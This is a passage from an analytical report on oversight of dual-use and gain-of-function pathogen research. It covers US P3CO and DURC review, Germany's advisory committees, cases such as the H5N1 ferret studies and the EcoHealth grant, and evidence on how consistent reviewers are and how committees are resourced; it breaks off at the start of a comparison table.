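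Under the P3CO policy, *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed a small class of experiments before deciding whether to fund them. It reviewed proposals likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework does not list species. It excludes strains found in nature and changes that scientists make during disease surveillance or vaccine production.

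The virologist's plan to study a virus that may spread more easily would probably qualify if the virus could also spread among people. Her application would first go through ordinary scientific review. If it passed, staff at the funding agency would decide whether the work was reasonably likely to involve an enhanced pathogen. If so, they would have to refer it to the department, where a group with members from fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health would judge it against eight criteria.

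Some of the criteria concern the quality of the science and the handling of the results. The harder ones require the group to find that the benefits to society justify the risks, that no safer method would answer the question equally well, and that the virologist and her university could respond quickly to an accident or a security breach. The group must also find the research ethically justifiable. If a proposal fails any of the eight criteria, the group recommends against funding. Otherwise it can recommend funding outright, or on condition that the virologist changes certain experiments or adds precautions. The funding agency then makes the decision and writes any conditions into the grant.

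So the department's group asks whether the government should fund the experiment at all, while the IRE focuses mostly on how to conduct and publish it. The group also considers accidents, which at a university are mainly the IBC's responsibility. Like the IRE, the group reviews only projects referred to it, in its case by the agency considering funding them.

HHS lists a real project with nearly the same subject as the virologist's, *Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals*. It passed scientific review in 2013, but the 2014 funding pause stopped the relevant experiments. The department's group reviewed the project in 2018 and accepted it with changes, and those experiments received funding in 2019.

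If the funding agency has already classed a project as dual use research of concern (DURC) and agreed on a mitigation plan, the university's institutional review entity (IRE) can skip the earlier steps and go straight to the yearly reviews.

### Why scientists comply

The committee's five members, most of whom may well work for the same university as the virologist, get their authority largely from federal money. When a university applies for life-science funds, it has to certify that it follows the policy. If it breaks the policy, the government can cut off funding for the project and for other life-science research at the institution. Even administrators with no interest in influenza therefore have a strong reason to make sure that the virologist fills in her form.

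Once a university takes any federal money for life-science research, the policy covers all its work with the listed agents, even projects paid for by a private donor. A company that takes no such money is exempt, though the policy encourages it to set up its own review. The Congressional Research Service says in *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) that it is hard to know how much privately funded research a wider rule would cover.

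The committee also deals with a particular person on each project, the principal investigator. The institution chooses this person to direct the work, and they answer for it to the institution or the funder. The investigator meets the committee, trains the staff and carries out the plan, and is clearly responsible if a condition is not met.

Finally, the virus is kept in a particular laboratory. All 15 listed agents are also "select agents", and by law anyone who wants to keep them must register, undergo a federal background check and follow security rules, regardless of who funds the work. The university can therefore find out which of its laboratories hold avian influenza and notice if one of them has never contacted the IRE. A biosafety officer can inspect the rooms and, if necessary, have them closed. The government wanted a separate review for DURC because the select agent rules control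 the material but not what scientists learn from it.

This reliance on physical material also limits what the committee sees. The 2014 policy applied only to direct work with the listed agents. Officials had asked whether it should also cover computer modelling, and two commenters were in favour, but the government kept the scope narrow because the process was new to many institutions. The policy would have required an IRE to review the virology laboratory's plan to connect an AI model to sequence-design software only if the laboratory also handled a listed virus.

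### Germany's advisory committees

Germany's system has a much wider scope and much less power. In 2014 the country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, recommended that research institutions set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known as KEFs. By September 2024 Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 institutions. A joint committee of the DFG and the Leopoldina writes model statutes and guidance for the KEFs but leaves individual cases to the institutions. The joint committee's mandate now runs until 2030, according to the Leopoldina.

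A KEF's remit is defined by a project's risks rather than by a list of pathogens. Under the model statutes, researchers in any field should seek its advice before they begin a project with significant security-relevant risks to, for example, life, health, freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. In 2022 and 2023, KEFs considered projects in engineering and computer science as well as biology, and in several cases the main concern was a foreign partner's links to the military.

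The joint committee offers questions and deliberately sets no "red lines". A KEF asks what the researchers and their sponsors want to achieve, whether the risky findings would be new or are already published, and how likely and how damaging direct misuse would be. It also asks what harm might follow if nobody did the research, for instance if a dangerous influenza strain later emerged naturally and nobody had studied it. American reviewers weigh a project's benefits too, but this question makes a KEF consider the harm that refusing it could cause.

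In Germany, the virologist might well receive conditions like those in an American mitigation plan. KEFs have asked scientists to consult them again before publishing risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens, and have recommended stricter containment than the state authority required. Their reviews take between one week and three months. But KEFs only advise, and their main difficulty is getting researchers to consult them. The people responsible for the subject at German institutions rated their KEF's visibility below 50 percent on average. The joint committee's four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, nine of which ended in outright negative advice. The true number is probably a good deal higher, since only about half of those contacted answered the latest survey.

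Funders and legislators partly make up for the lack of compulsion. The DFG wants to see a KEF's opinion with the grant application if the university's own rules require one. Some of the federal research ministry's funding programmes require applicants to consult a KEF if their institution has one. University laws in four German states call for research ethics committees to be involved.

A KEF's scope is wide enough that it can consider a project involving no pathogen. Members of the joint committee tested their questions in a simulated review of a study in which scientists had used drug-discovery software to predict toxic molecules. The study would not have needed an IRE's review under the American policy of 2014, because the scientists handled none of the 15 agents.

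## What have the committees changed, and what have they missed?

From December 2017 to July 2025, the P3CO group at the US health department (HHS) reviewed four projects. Three went ahead in modified form, and one got no funding. These figures come from *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The reviews clearly made a difference to these four projects, but it is much harder to tell how many others should have come before the group and didn't.

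### Four projects

All four proposals came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in research on potential pandemic pathogens. *Research Reviews*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the process, briefly describes each proposal.

Two of the projects the group reviewed were influenza studies that the 2014 pause had interrupted, including *Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals*. The group accepted both in 2018 after deciding that no safer method would answer their questions equally well, and it asked for changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. In an earlier audit, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO compared the award documents with the group's advice and found that NIAID had added conditions that matched the advice, including extra reports.

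NIAID referred another influenza project in 2019, and the official accounts of the review differ. ASPR says the group found the enhanced-pathogen experiments unacceptable as proposed. According to GAO, the group found the project acceptable with more safeguards, and NIH then funded a revised version that used other methods. Either way, NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work.

The last referral came in 2024. The group rejected the enhanced-pathogen experiments, and NIAID funded no part of the project. HHS doesn't publish proposals it turns down, so outsiders can't examine the only project the review process stopped completely.

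Figures for other kinds of review are patchy.

| Type of oversight | Period | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause on some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | From October 2014 | 21 | Government paused money for the affected experiments |
| P3CO review | December 2017 to July 2025 | 4 | 3 modified, 1 unfunded |
| NIH support for work with the 15 listed agents | December 2017 to June 2024 | About 200 to 300 a year | Number found to be DURC not public |
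| FDA review of pathogen research | Up to 2024 | Not public | No refusals because of research risk |
| Federal approval of "restricted experiments" | 2024 | 2 | Both approved |

The NIH figures include a project in every year it runs, so adding the years together would count many projects several times. A laboratory needs federal approval before it can do a restricted experiment with a select agent. One example is making a pathogen resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations in 2024, and it reported that both requests for approval that year involved botulinum toxin made with engineered genes.

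It is hard to tell how strict reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were from the absence of refusals there. FDA officials told GAO that a committee can send a proposal back for changes and won't approve it until the researcher has dealt with every concern, so a project could change a great deal without being refused. ASPR reported funding no DURC or enhanced-pathogen research, but it has a rule against funding any gain-of-function work.

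The most useful numbers are not public. Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies regularly tell the White House how many of their projects use a listed agent, how many of those could produce one of the seven effects, and how many turn out to be DURC. Those figures would show outsiders how much of the work the reviewers considered dangerous. HHS sent such a report in December 2024 but did not publish it.

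### The bird flu papers

The best-known test of dual-use review came before the government had written its DURC and P3CO policies. In 2011 two teams found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways are much like people's. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people.

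Fouchier's team gave H5N1 a few mutations, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread without direct contact. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the swine flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. Both teams wanted to know which changes might let bird flu start a pandemic by itself.

NIH had partly funded the research, but no DURC policy yet required anyone to weigh the risk of misuse before the work began. When the government asked NSABB, its expert biosecurity board, for advice that autumn, the teams had already made the viruses and sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board was too late to suggest a different experiment, so it could only advise on what to publish.

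In December 2011 NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. It had never given such advice before, and the advice was not binding. The editors wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but officials never got such a system working, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza experts, favoured publishing in full after a delay.

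NSABB met again at the end of March, with revised manuscripts and a classified briefing to consider. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and it voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. It reasoned that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help people watching for dangerous strains in nature. Both papers were out by the end of June.

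The reversal was defensible on the new evidence. But if reviewers had seen the proposals, they could have asked for a less dangerous strain or agreed in advance with the teams on what to publish. By March 2012, the practical choice was between publishing everything and relying on a system for sharing information confidentially that did not exist.

The government published its first DURC policy in the same week as the second vote. Later, with P3CO, it moved federal review of the riskiest work to before funding. *Science* reported in 2019 that Kawaoka and Fouchier led the two projects the P3CO group had cleared. This time, the two scientists had gone through a review early enough to change their experiments.

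Scientists still disagree about the value of the ferret studies. Some authors whose work GAO reviewed credit the studies with identifying mutations that could let H5N1 evolve to spread among people. Others argue that such work has not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought that this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Reviewers who have to weigh benefits against risks before an experiment begins have even less evidence.

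### How projects stay out of review

In January 2023, within days of each other, GAO published its audit of P3CO and NSABB approved, with minor changes, 13 findings on P3CO and the DURC policies, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*. Both bodies concluded that the government could be missing research that deserved review.

Committees miss some dual-use research partly because the DURC policies rely on fixed lists. NSABB (2023) judged that the policies seemed to have worked as intended, but only for "a small fraction of the life sciences research enterprise". The 15 listed agents include no coronavirus, and work that uses only the genes of a listed agent also falls outside the policy. NSABB recommended applying the seven effects to any pathogen or toxin that could harm people, animals or plants. Some institutions already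 did this voluntarily, which gave their committees more work.

A list can also lag behind events for good reasons. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that they had left SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, off the select agent list because listing it would have slowed the pandemic response. Laboratories would have had to report every patient sample that contained the virus, and only registered laboratories could have worked on treatments, using staff who had passed background checks. The law lets CDC waive such requirements in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

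In November 2021 CDC added one group of viruses to the list of regulated pathogens: those made by inserting genes for harmful traits from the original SARS virus into SARS-CoV-2. It acted after an official at a research institution voluntarily told the agency about a planned experiment. Without that disclosure, CDC might not have learned of the gap until someone published the results.

Another weakness is who decides whether to refer a project. Under the DURC policy it is the scientist, and under P3CO it is the funding agency. NSABB found that P3CO gave scientists and universities too small a role, although they know the work best. It also wanted a way to ensure that they carry out their duties under the DURC policy. Both policies leave that decision with someone who may well want the project to go ahead, since the scientist designed it and the agency is already considering funding it. NIAID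 reduced this risk by having a committee re-examine the proposals its programme officers had picked out.

The wording of the rules also left room for error. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but HHS never defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean that such a pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. If it had to be certain, almost no experiment would qualify, because scientists usually do experiments to find out what will happen. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials considered it clear enough, yet NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer a proposal if in doubt.

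GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for the phrase and tell the public more about how the group worked. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either one.

NSABB also objected to the definition of the pathogens. A virus had to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, so reviewers might overlook one that spread fast but killed a smaller share of those infected. NSABB proposed that moderate levels of either trait could be enough, if the pathogen would also severely threaten public health or national security.

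P3CO's exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine work applied regardless of what pathogen might result. A team could, for instance, make a virus grow faster for vaccine production without sending the project to the HHS group. NSABB wanted to abolish these blanket exemptions and judge each project by what it might produce, with a fast procedure for urgent work. Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University, defended the exemptions, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023). He argued that the greatest new viral threats come from nature, and that delays could hold back antiviral drugs and weaken the search for new variants. These are strong reasons for a fast review, but they don't show that a surveillance or vaccine project can never produce a dangerous virus.

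Finally, a laboratory could avoid both the DURC policy and P3CO by taking no federal money. HHS may not know that a privately funded laboratory exists if it holds no select agents, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhanced-pathogen research had private funding. In 2016 and again in 2023, NSABB recommended that oversight cover privately funded work. Congress might have to give agencies new powers before they could do this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023).

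### Two coronavirus projects

In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which did part of the laboratory work.

NIH officials told GAO that the grant did not need P3CO review. They said that nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans, so the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and that NIH did not expect the planned experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. However, according to GAO, a 2013 study had already found that a coronavirus from a horseshoe bat could infect human cells. Infecting cells in a dish is much weaker evidence than infecting a person, but a rule that requires evidence of human infection is a poor guide to newly discovered viruses.

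NIH noticed a risk later, when EcoHealth's report on the second year of the grant described chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses. NIH then required the researchers to stop work on any chimera that grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. Letters that *The Intercept* published in 2021 show that EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had proposed this limit.

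Accounts of what happened next differ. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that one chimera had made mice sicker than the parent virus did, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately, as its grant required. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in April 2018, and that NIH had reviewed them and not asked for further review. EcoHealth also denied that the work was gain-of-function research, though critics, including the Rutgers biologist Richard Ebright, maintained that it was. Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told a House committee in 2024 that the answer depended on the definition. He said NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the general sense, but not the kind that required special review.

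NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to supervise its partner adequately, and ended that part of the grant. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general criticised both EcoHealth and NIH, finding that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth effectively. Two years later HHS barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic.

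The grant avoided departmental review because of a prediction about what the experiments would do. After that, its safety depended on a growth limit that the grantee had suggested and on timely reports about work in another country. A better definition of "reasonably anticipated" might have sent the proposal to the HHS group, but it would not have helped NIH find out what was happening in Wuhan.

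The Boston University case involved different gaps. In October 2022, scientists there posted a study of a chimera that combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. In one experiment on mice bred to be especially vulnerable, the chimera killed 80 percent, Omicron killed none, and the early strain killed all.

The university said the work had not made the virus more dangerous, since the chimera was less deadly to the mice than the early strain. Its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and the city's public health commission had approved the research. The university also said it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell NIAID about them. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, told the news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this work and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it beforehand.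 NIAID had funded the laboratory in other ways, and the scientists had acknowledged that support in their paper.

GAO noted that the select agent rules did not apply because both parts of the chimera came from strains of SARS-CoV-2, not the original SARS virus. The DURC policy did not apply either, because its list included no coronaviruses. If the university's account of the funding is right, there was also no proposal for the P3CO group to review.

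Whether the team had "enhanced" a virus depends on the comparison. The chimera was less lethal in mice than the early strain but far more lethal than Omicron, the variant then circulating. A reviewer who saw the plan in advance could have asked which comparison mattered, and what the scientists would do if the chimera turned out worse than both. The local committee reviewed the project's safety, but no federal reviewer had to consider whether the experiment was worth its risk.

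### What a count of four can mean

The P3CO record may be short because few scientists want to do this kind of work. In 2016, NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. CDC told GAO that it had received no funding requests for enhanced-pathogen research as of September 2022, and FDA had funded none.

The 2014 pause affected 21 projects, more than five times as many as the P3CO group later saw. The figures are not directly comparable because the pause covered more kinds of experiment. It applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, whereas P3CO covered only work involving a pathogen likely to cause a pandemic. The narrower definition must account for some of the difference, but nobody has published enough to say how much.

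Scientists may also have changed their plans before a referral. GAO reports that when NIAID's committee decided a proposal needed departmental review, the applicants could proceed with it, modify or remove the experiments in question, or submit a new proposal. Those who removed the risky part would not appear among the four, even though the policy had worked as intended. The 2019 project suggests that such changes were feasible, since NIH could still fund the rest of it.

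Deterrence would leave even less evidence. A virologist who expects a long review by a group whose members HHS does not name might choose a safer question and never write the proposal. That could prevent a dangerous experiment, but also a valuable one that the group would have approved.

The agencies may instead have failed to refer projects that they should have. The vague standard, the exemptions and the EcoHealth grant make this plausible but don't show how often it happened. The EcoHealth example is also contested, because NIH still maintains that the grant did not meet the definition.

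The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because it starts only when a proposal reaches the HHS group. Outsiders would also need to know how many proposals NIAID's staff flagged, how many its committee cleared, and how many applicants changed or withdrew their plans. An independent reviewer would also have to read a sample of the proposals that nobody flagged. GAO did not do this in its 2026 audit, which covered the agencies' written procedures without testing whether staff had followed them. The audit also left out the procedures for money that a grantee passes on to a partner, the arrangement that caused trouble in the EcoHealth case.

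Harm is also a poor measure of the committees' effect, because serious accidents are so rare that several years without one could result from good review, good laboratory practice or luck. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak or illness that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern, although some authors thought COVID-19 might have, and one of the eight experts was convinced it had.

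HHS could publish more without much danger. NIH officials have argued that reviewers need confidentiality to criticise proposals frankly, and CDC officials cited security and trade secrets. HHS staff have also received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. These are good reasons to withhold names and experimental details, but they hardly apply to yearly totals. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies, and ASPR and CDC officials told GAO they would support releasing similar totals. GAO recommended this in January 2026. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more openness once a new policy was in place.

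Even complete totals would miss the experiments that scientists decided not to propose. To learn about those, someone would have to ask the virologists.

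## Do expert reviewers agree, and do they have the means to review?

A project that does reach a committee may get a different answer depending on the university. There was little evidence on this until Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) had a group of experienced reviewers judge the same four projects for *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. The reviewers' judgements differed widely.

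### Four projects and eighteen experts

The projects came from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams spend a summer on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new abilities. One concerned insect vectors, which carry an agent from one host to another, and a second concerned ways of escaping the immune system. A third used amino acids outside the usual set that cells use to build proteins, and a fourth involved psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms.

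Between July and November 2021, 18 experts and 49 recent iGEM students read anonymised packets of four to eight pages on the four projects. Participants did not have to assess every project, so each received ratings from 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students. They first answered questions adapted from the government's 2014 guide for DURC committees, such as what harm might follow and how likely it was. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight possible measures, ranging from more training to stopping the project. Greene and colleagues counted a measure as endorsed if the participant wanted the team to at least consider it seriously.

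For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible levels. The average ratings of three projects were too close for statistical tests to distinguish. Two experts picked at random agreed on about 60 percent of the measures. They agreed more often, 81 percent of the time, about changing or stopping a project, because few experts endorsed either. Two of the eight experts who answered endorsed stopping the insect project, and one of eight endorsed stopping the psilocybin project. On the milder measures, agreement fell to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent that two people tossing coins would reach.

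The experts' estimates of how much of today's synthetic biology has the potential to be DURC also ranged from 3 to 100 percent. The question may partly explain this range, since a cautious person can say that almost any research has that potential. Greene and colleagues believe that the large majority of projects have little or none.

The experts' ratings of the projects varied about as much as the students'. On average, the experts rated the risk about 0.6 points lower. Most of that gap came from the psilocybin project, perhaps because the students counted illegal drugs as a dual-use problem and the experts didn't. The students rated each project before and after working through the questions from the government's guide, and on average their ratings did not change.

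These results may well overstate the disagreement in real committees. The samples were small, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 points or more between experts and students. The experts worked alone, without colleagues to argue with or a research team to question, and several wrote that they lacked information. None of the projects involved a listed agent or effect, so none would have needed review under the DURC policies. iGEM also bans work with the most dangerous pathogens, which left projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. Experts would probably agree much more about a plan to make H5N1 spread through the air. But a committee can identify that kind of project from a list, and its judgement matters most for borderline projects.

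### Counting the votes

A university's institutional review entity (IRE) needs at least five members. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of qualified experts would endorse stopping the insect project, as in the study, five experts picked at random would include none of them about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). For the psilocybin project, where one expert in eight endorsed stopping, the figure is 51 percent. These estimates are rough because they rest on the answers of three people. But a group that starts out in agreement tends to grow more confident as it talks, so an objection that nobody holds at the start is unlikely to emerge later.

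Even when the objectors are in the room, the result depends on how the committee counts votes. Suppose that 30 percent of qualified reviewers would flag a certain project as needing special precautions, and that five of them, picked at random, vote independently. The chance that none of the five flags it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so at least one does so about 83 percent of the time. For a majority, the chances of exactly three, four and five flags have to be added together:

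10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

A majority therefore flags the project only about 16 percent of the time. The same calculation for other projects gives these results:

| Share of qualified reviewers who would flag the project | Chance that at least one of five flags it | Chance that at least two do | Chance that a majority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
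| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

The voting rule can matter as much as the risk. A five-member committee that acts on a single vote will flag a project that worries one reviewer in ten 41 percent of the time, while one that needs a majority will flag a project that worries three in ten only 16 percent of the time, although the second project is probably more dangerous. Adding members doesn't solve this. For the project that worries three in ten, going from five reviewers to nine raises the chance of at least one vote to flag it to 96 percent and lowers the chance of a majority to 10 percent.

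Members of a real committee hear each other's arguments, so their votes aren't independent. One member who has noticed a real danger may persuade the rest, or may keep quiet in front of senior colleagues. But if a single vote were enough to act on, a reviewer who thinks that all synthetic biology has DURC potential could hold up every project in the field. A reasonable compromise would be to seek an outside opinion after one objection, but to require a majority to stop the work. Anyone setting up a committee to review AI deployments will also have to choose a rule, preferably before the first hard case.

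### Better forms and clearer words

Some of the remedies that Greene and colleagues propose would take little effort. Members could form their views privately and each present them before any discussion, which makes it harder for a confident or senior member to dominate. Review forms could have members specify what harm they fear and how it would come about. The forms could also state whether illegal drugs count, and include background figures on how often such projects succeed and how many people have the skills to misuse them. Where reviewers already agree, a standing rule could replace the discussion. For example, participants recommended tighter security for the psilocybin project more than 80 percent of the time, so tighter security could be the default for research on mind-altering drugs.

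Even with better information, reviewers would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they say sets a risk limit so low that virtually everyone would accept it, then requires whatever precautions will keep the risk below it. They concede that misuse of biology is much harder to model than a reactor accident, partly because it depends on what malicious people decide to do. More practically, they suggest making precautions cheaper, since reviewers needn't agree on the size of a risk if guarding against it costs little. They tested none of these remedies. The students' unchanged ratings are a reason to doubt that a better form alone would achieve much.

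Part of the disagreement comes from unclear wording in the rules. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the merged DURC and P3CO policy of May 2024. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants did not know how to interpret words such as "directly", "reasonably" and "highly", and expected institutions to apply them differently. The policy covered changes to the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect, and one participant said that researchers at the university made such changes all the time with fairly ordinary organisms. Another asked what a risk mitigation plan had to contain and who would grade it.

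The participants wanted case studies, like those NIH had published for the 2014 policy, and a phone number they could call. They also saw a drawback to precise definitions, since a list of agents can lead people to think that everything not on it is safe.

### Staff, money and time

Clear rules still need people to apply them. In March and April 2024, 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, about half of those invited, responded to a survey on the 2014 DURC policy and P3CO. The results cover the 520 who worked in the United States, many of whom skipped questions. Of the 392 who gave the size of their institution's team, 149 said it had one or two people and 19 said it had none. Of the 295 who described how they divided their time, 205 spent most or all of it on biosafety, which is mainly about accidents, and only 17 on biosecurity, which is about theft and deliberate harm.

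Respondents from larger teams were more likely to say that their institution reviewed experiments for dual-use risk beyond what the policy required. The figure was 20 percent for one-person teams, 66 percent for teams of four and 56 percent for teams of five or more. Respondents from the largest teams also rated their institution's system for reporting violations at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for one-person teams. These differences don't prove that hiring more staff improves review, because institutions with larger teams also do more of the risky research and so have more practice reviewing it.

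Respondents at academic institutions rated financial support for oversight highest where the law required that oversight. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave 2.87 for select agents, 2.13 for DURC and 1.83 for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

On average, respondents gave the DURC policy 2.80 out of 5 for reducing risk and P3CO 2.65, both a little below "moderately effective". These scores are opinions rather than measurements of risk, and some respondents would benefit from bigger budgets. But the respondents run the system, and they weren't enthusiastic about it. More than 60 said their workplace did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens, far more than the four projects HHS reviewed, although they may have used a looser definition.

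Smaller institutions have the most trouble staffing an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) records a discussion in which campus safety staff from schools with small research programmes said it was often hard to staff one properly. One suggestion was to set aside a share of grant money for biosafety. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, wants biosafety oversight to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that review experiments on people and animals.

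Reviewing also takes a lot of reading. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the IBC at Virginia Tech, recalled that research protocols ran 50 to 100 pages each, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). If nobody on campus knew the pathogen, he had to find a reviewer at another institution.

Greene and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the DURC policies take too much time and discourage valuable work, yet still overlook research of concern. At the Reno workshop, one participant wanted to see "a benefit for all this paperwork", and another expected scientists to become "wordsmiths" who describe their experiments in ways that avoid the rules, according to Gillum and colleagues. In Boston, work in laboratories at the two highest containment levels also needs approval from an independent city committee. A Boston University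 official told Undark that the delays sometimes frustrate scientists and that the local rules don't necessarily make anybody safer. A city official answered that local inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone can't.

Neither official gave figures, and the evidence on delay is mostly anecdotal. The complaint is strongest for low-risk work, where a committee's approval is close to a formality. For an experiment that might start a pandemic, a delay of a few months seems acceptable. But disagreement among reviewers makes the complaint harder to dismiss. A scientist who waits five months for an approved plan may reasonably suspect that a committee elsewhere would have asked for different precautions or none.

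### Colleagues and customers

A university still has an interest in its grants even when committee members with a direct financial stake are kept out of a decision. Since an IBC can also serve as the IRE, the IBCs' record is also relevant to dual-use review. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who criticised the Wuhan grant, told Undark that leaving review to the institution that will do the research creates a "built-in conflict of interest". He had by then served on the Rutgers IBC for 20 years and thought it worked well.

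Adelman's experience shows how the pressure can affect an individual. He joined the Virginia Tech committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH decided the committee wasn't working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again. When he became chair, he was seeking tenure, which depends on the approval of senior colleagues, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work was not up to standard. Some of these conversations became confrontational. He came away convinced that IBCs can be effective, provided they have a committed chair and strong university support.

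Members of an outside committee don't have to judge their own colleagues, but the scientist's employer is their company's customer. By 2022, three companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs between them. One charged about $6,000 a year, and another, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six business days. Critics told Undark that a company with a reputation for refusing projects might lose business. Advarra's head of biosafety services replied that its reviewers' pay doesn't depend on their decisions and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation.

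NIH also has two roles, funding much of the research and overseeing the committees. In 2022 a senior NIH official said the agency did not audit IBCs, because that wasn't its job as a funder. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, thought institutions already had good reason to avoid a weak committee, because an accident would cause them trouble. Her argument holds for accidents, which tend to happen on the institution's own premises, but it applies less to misuse, where the harm may come years later and far away, caused by someone who has only read the results.

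### Opening the minutes

Outsiders could check on these conflicts if they knew what the committees decided and why. NIH has long required IBCs to give their minutes to anyone who asks. In 2004 Edward Hammond, co-founder of the Sunshine Project, a biological weapons watchdog group, asked 390 committees for theirs. Many universities refused, and some committees hardly seemed to exist. Hammond recalled that the committee at Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had not met for about ten years, if it had ever met.

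The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees, in which fewer than 5 percent provided "adequate" public oversight. The Sunshine Project was an activist group applying its own standard, but its findings bore directly on whether the government should have IBCs review dual-use research, which was undecided at the time. Hammond argued that giving IBCs this role would be "unsound, and potentially dangerous", according to GMWatch's *breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reposted news report. NIH's biotechnology office and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. That reply was not reassuring, since the DURC rules that followed were also broadly worded.

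Later evidence was mixed. In a 2010 survey by another group of researchers, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure the relevant experiments reached their IBC. In the autumn of 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes, and after six weeks none had sent any. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. The three meetings its reporter observed were serious. At Columbia, for example, a community member asked whether a laboratory wanting to study both the SARS and MERS viruses had adequate safeguards against mixing them.

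Committees have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing their minutes. Activists oppose some kinds of genetic research, virologists have received threats, and details such as a laboratory's location could help a thief. But Boston University, which studies Ebola, was already posting all its institutional biosafety committee minutes voluntarily.

NIH now requires institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, on a public website, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines it first issued in 1976. The draft policy, included in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would apply to all covered research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. A comparison published by NIH (2026) lists the main changes.

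| | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
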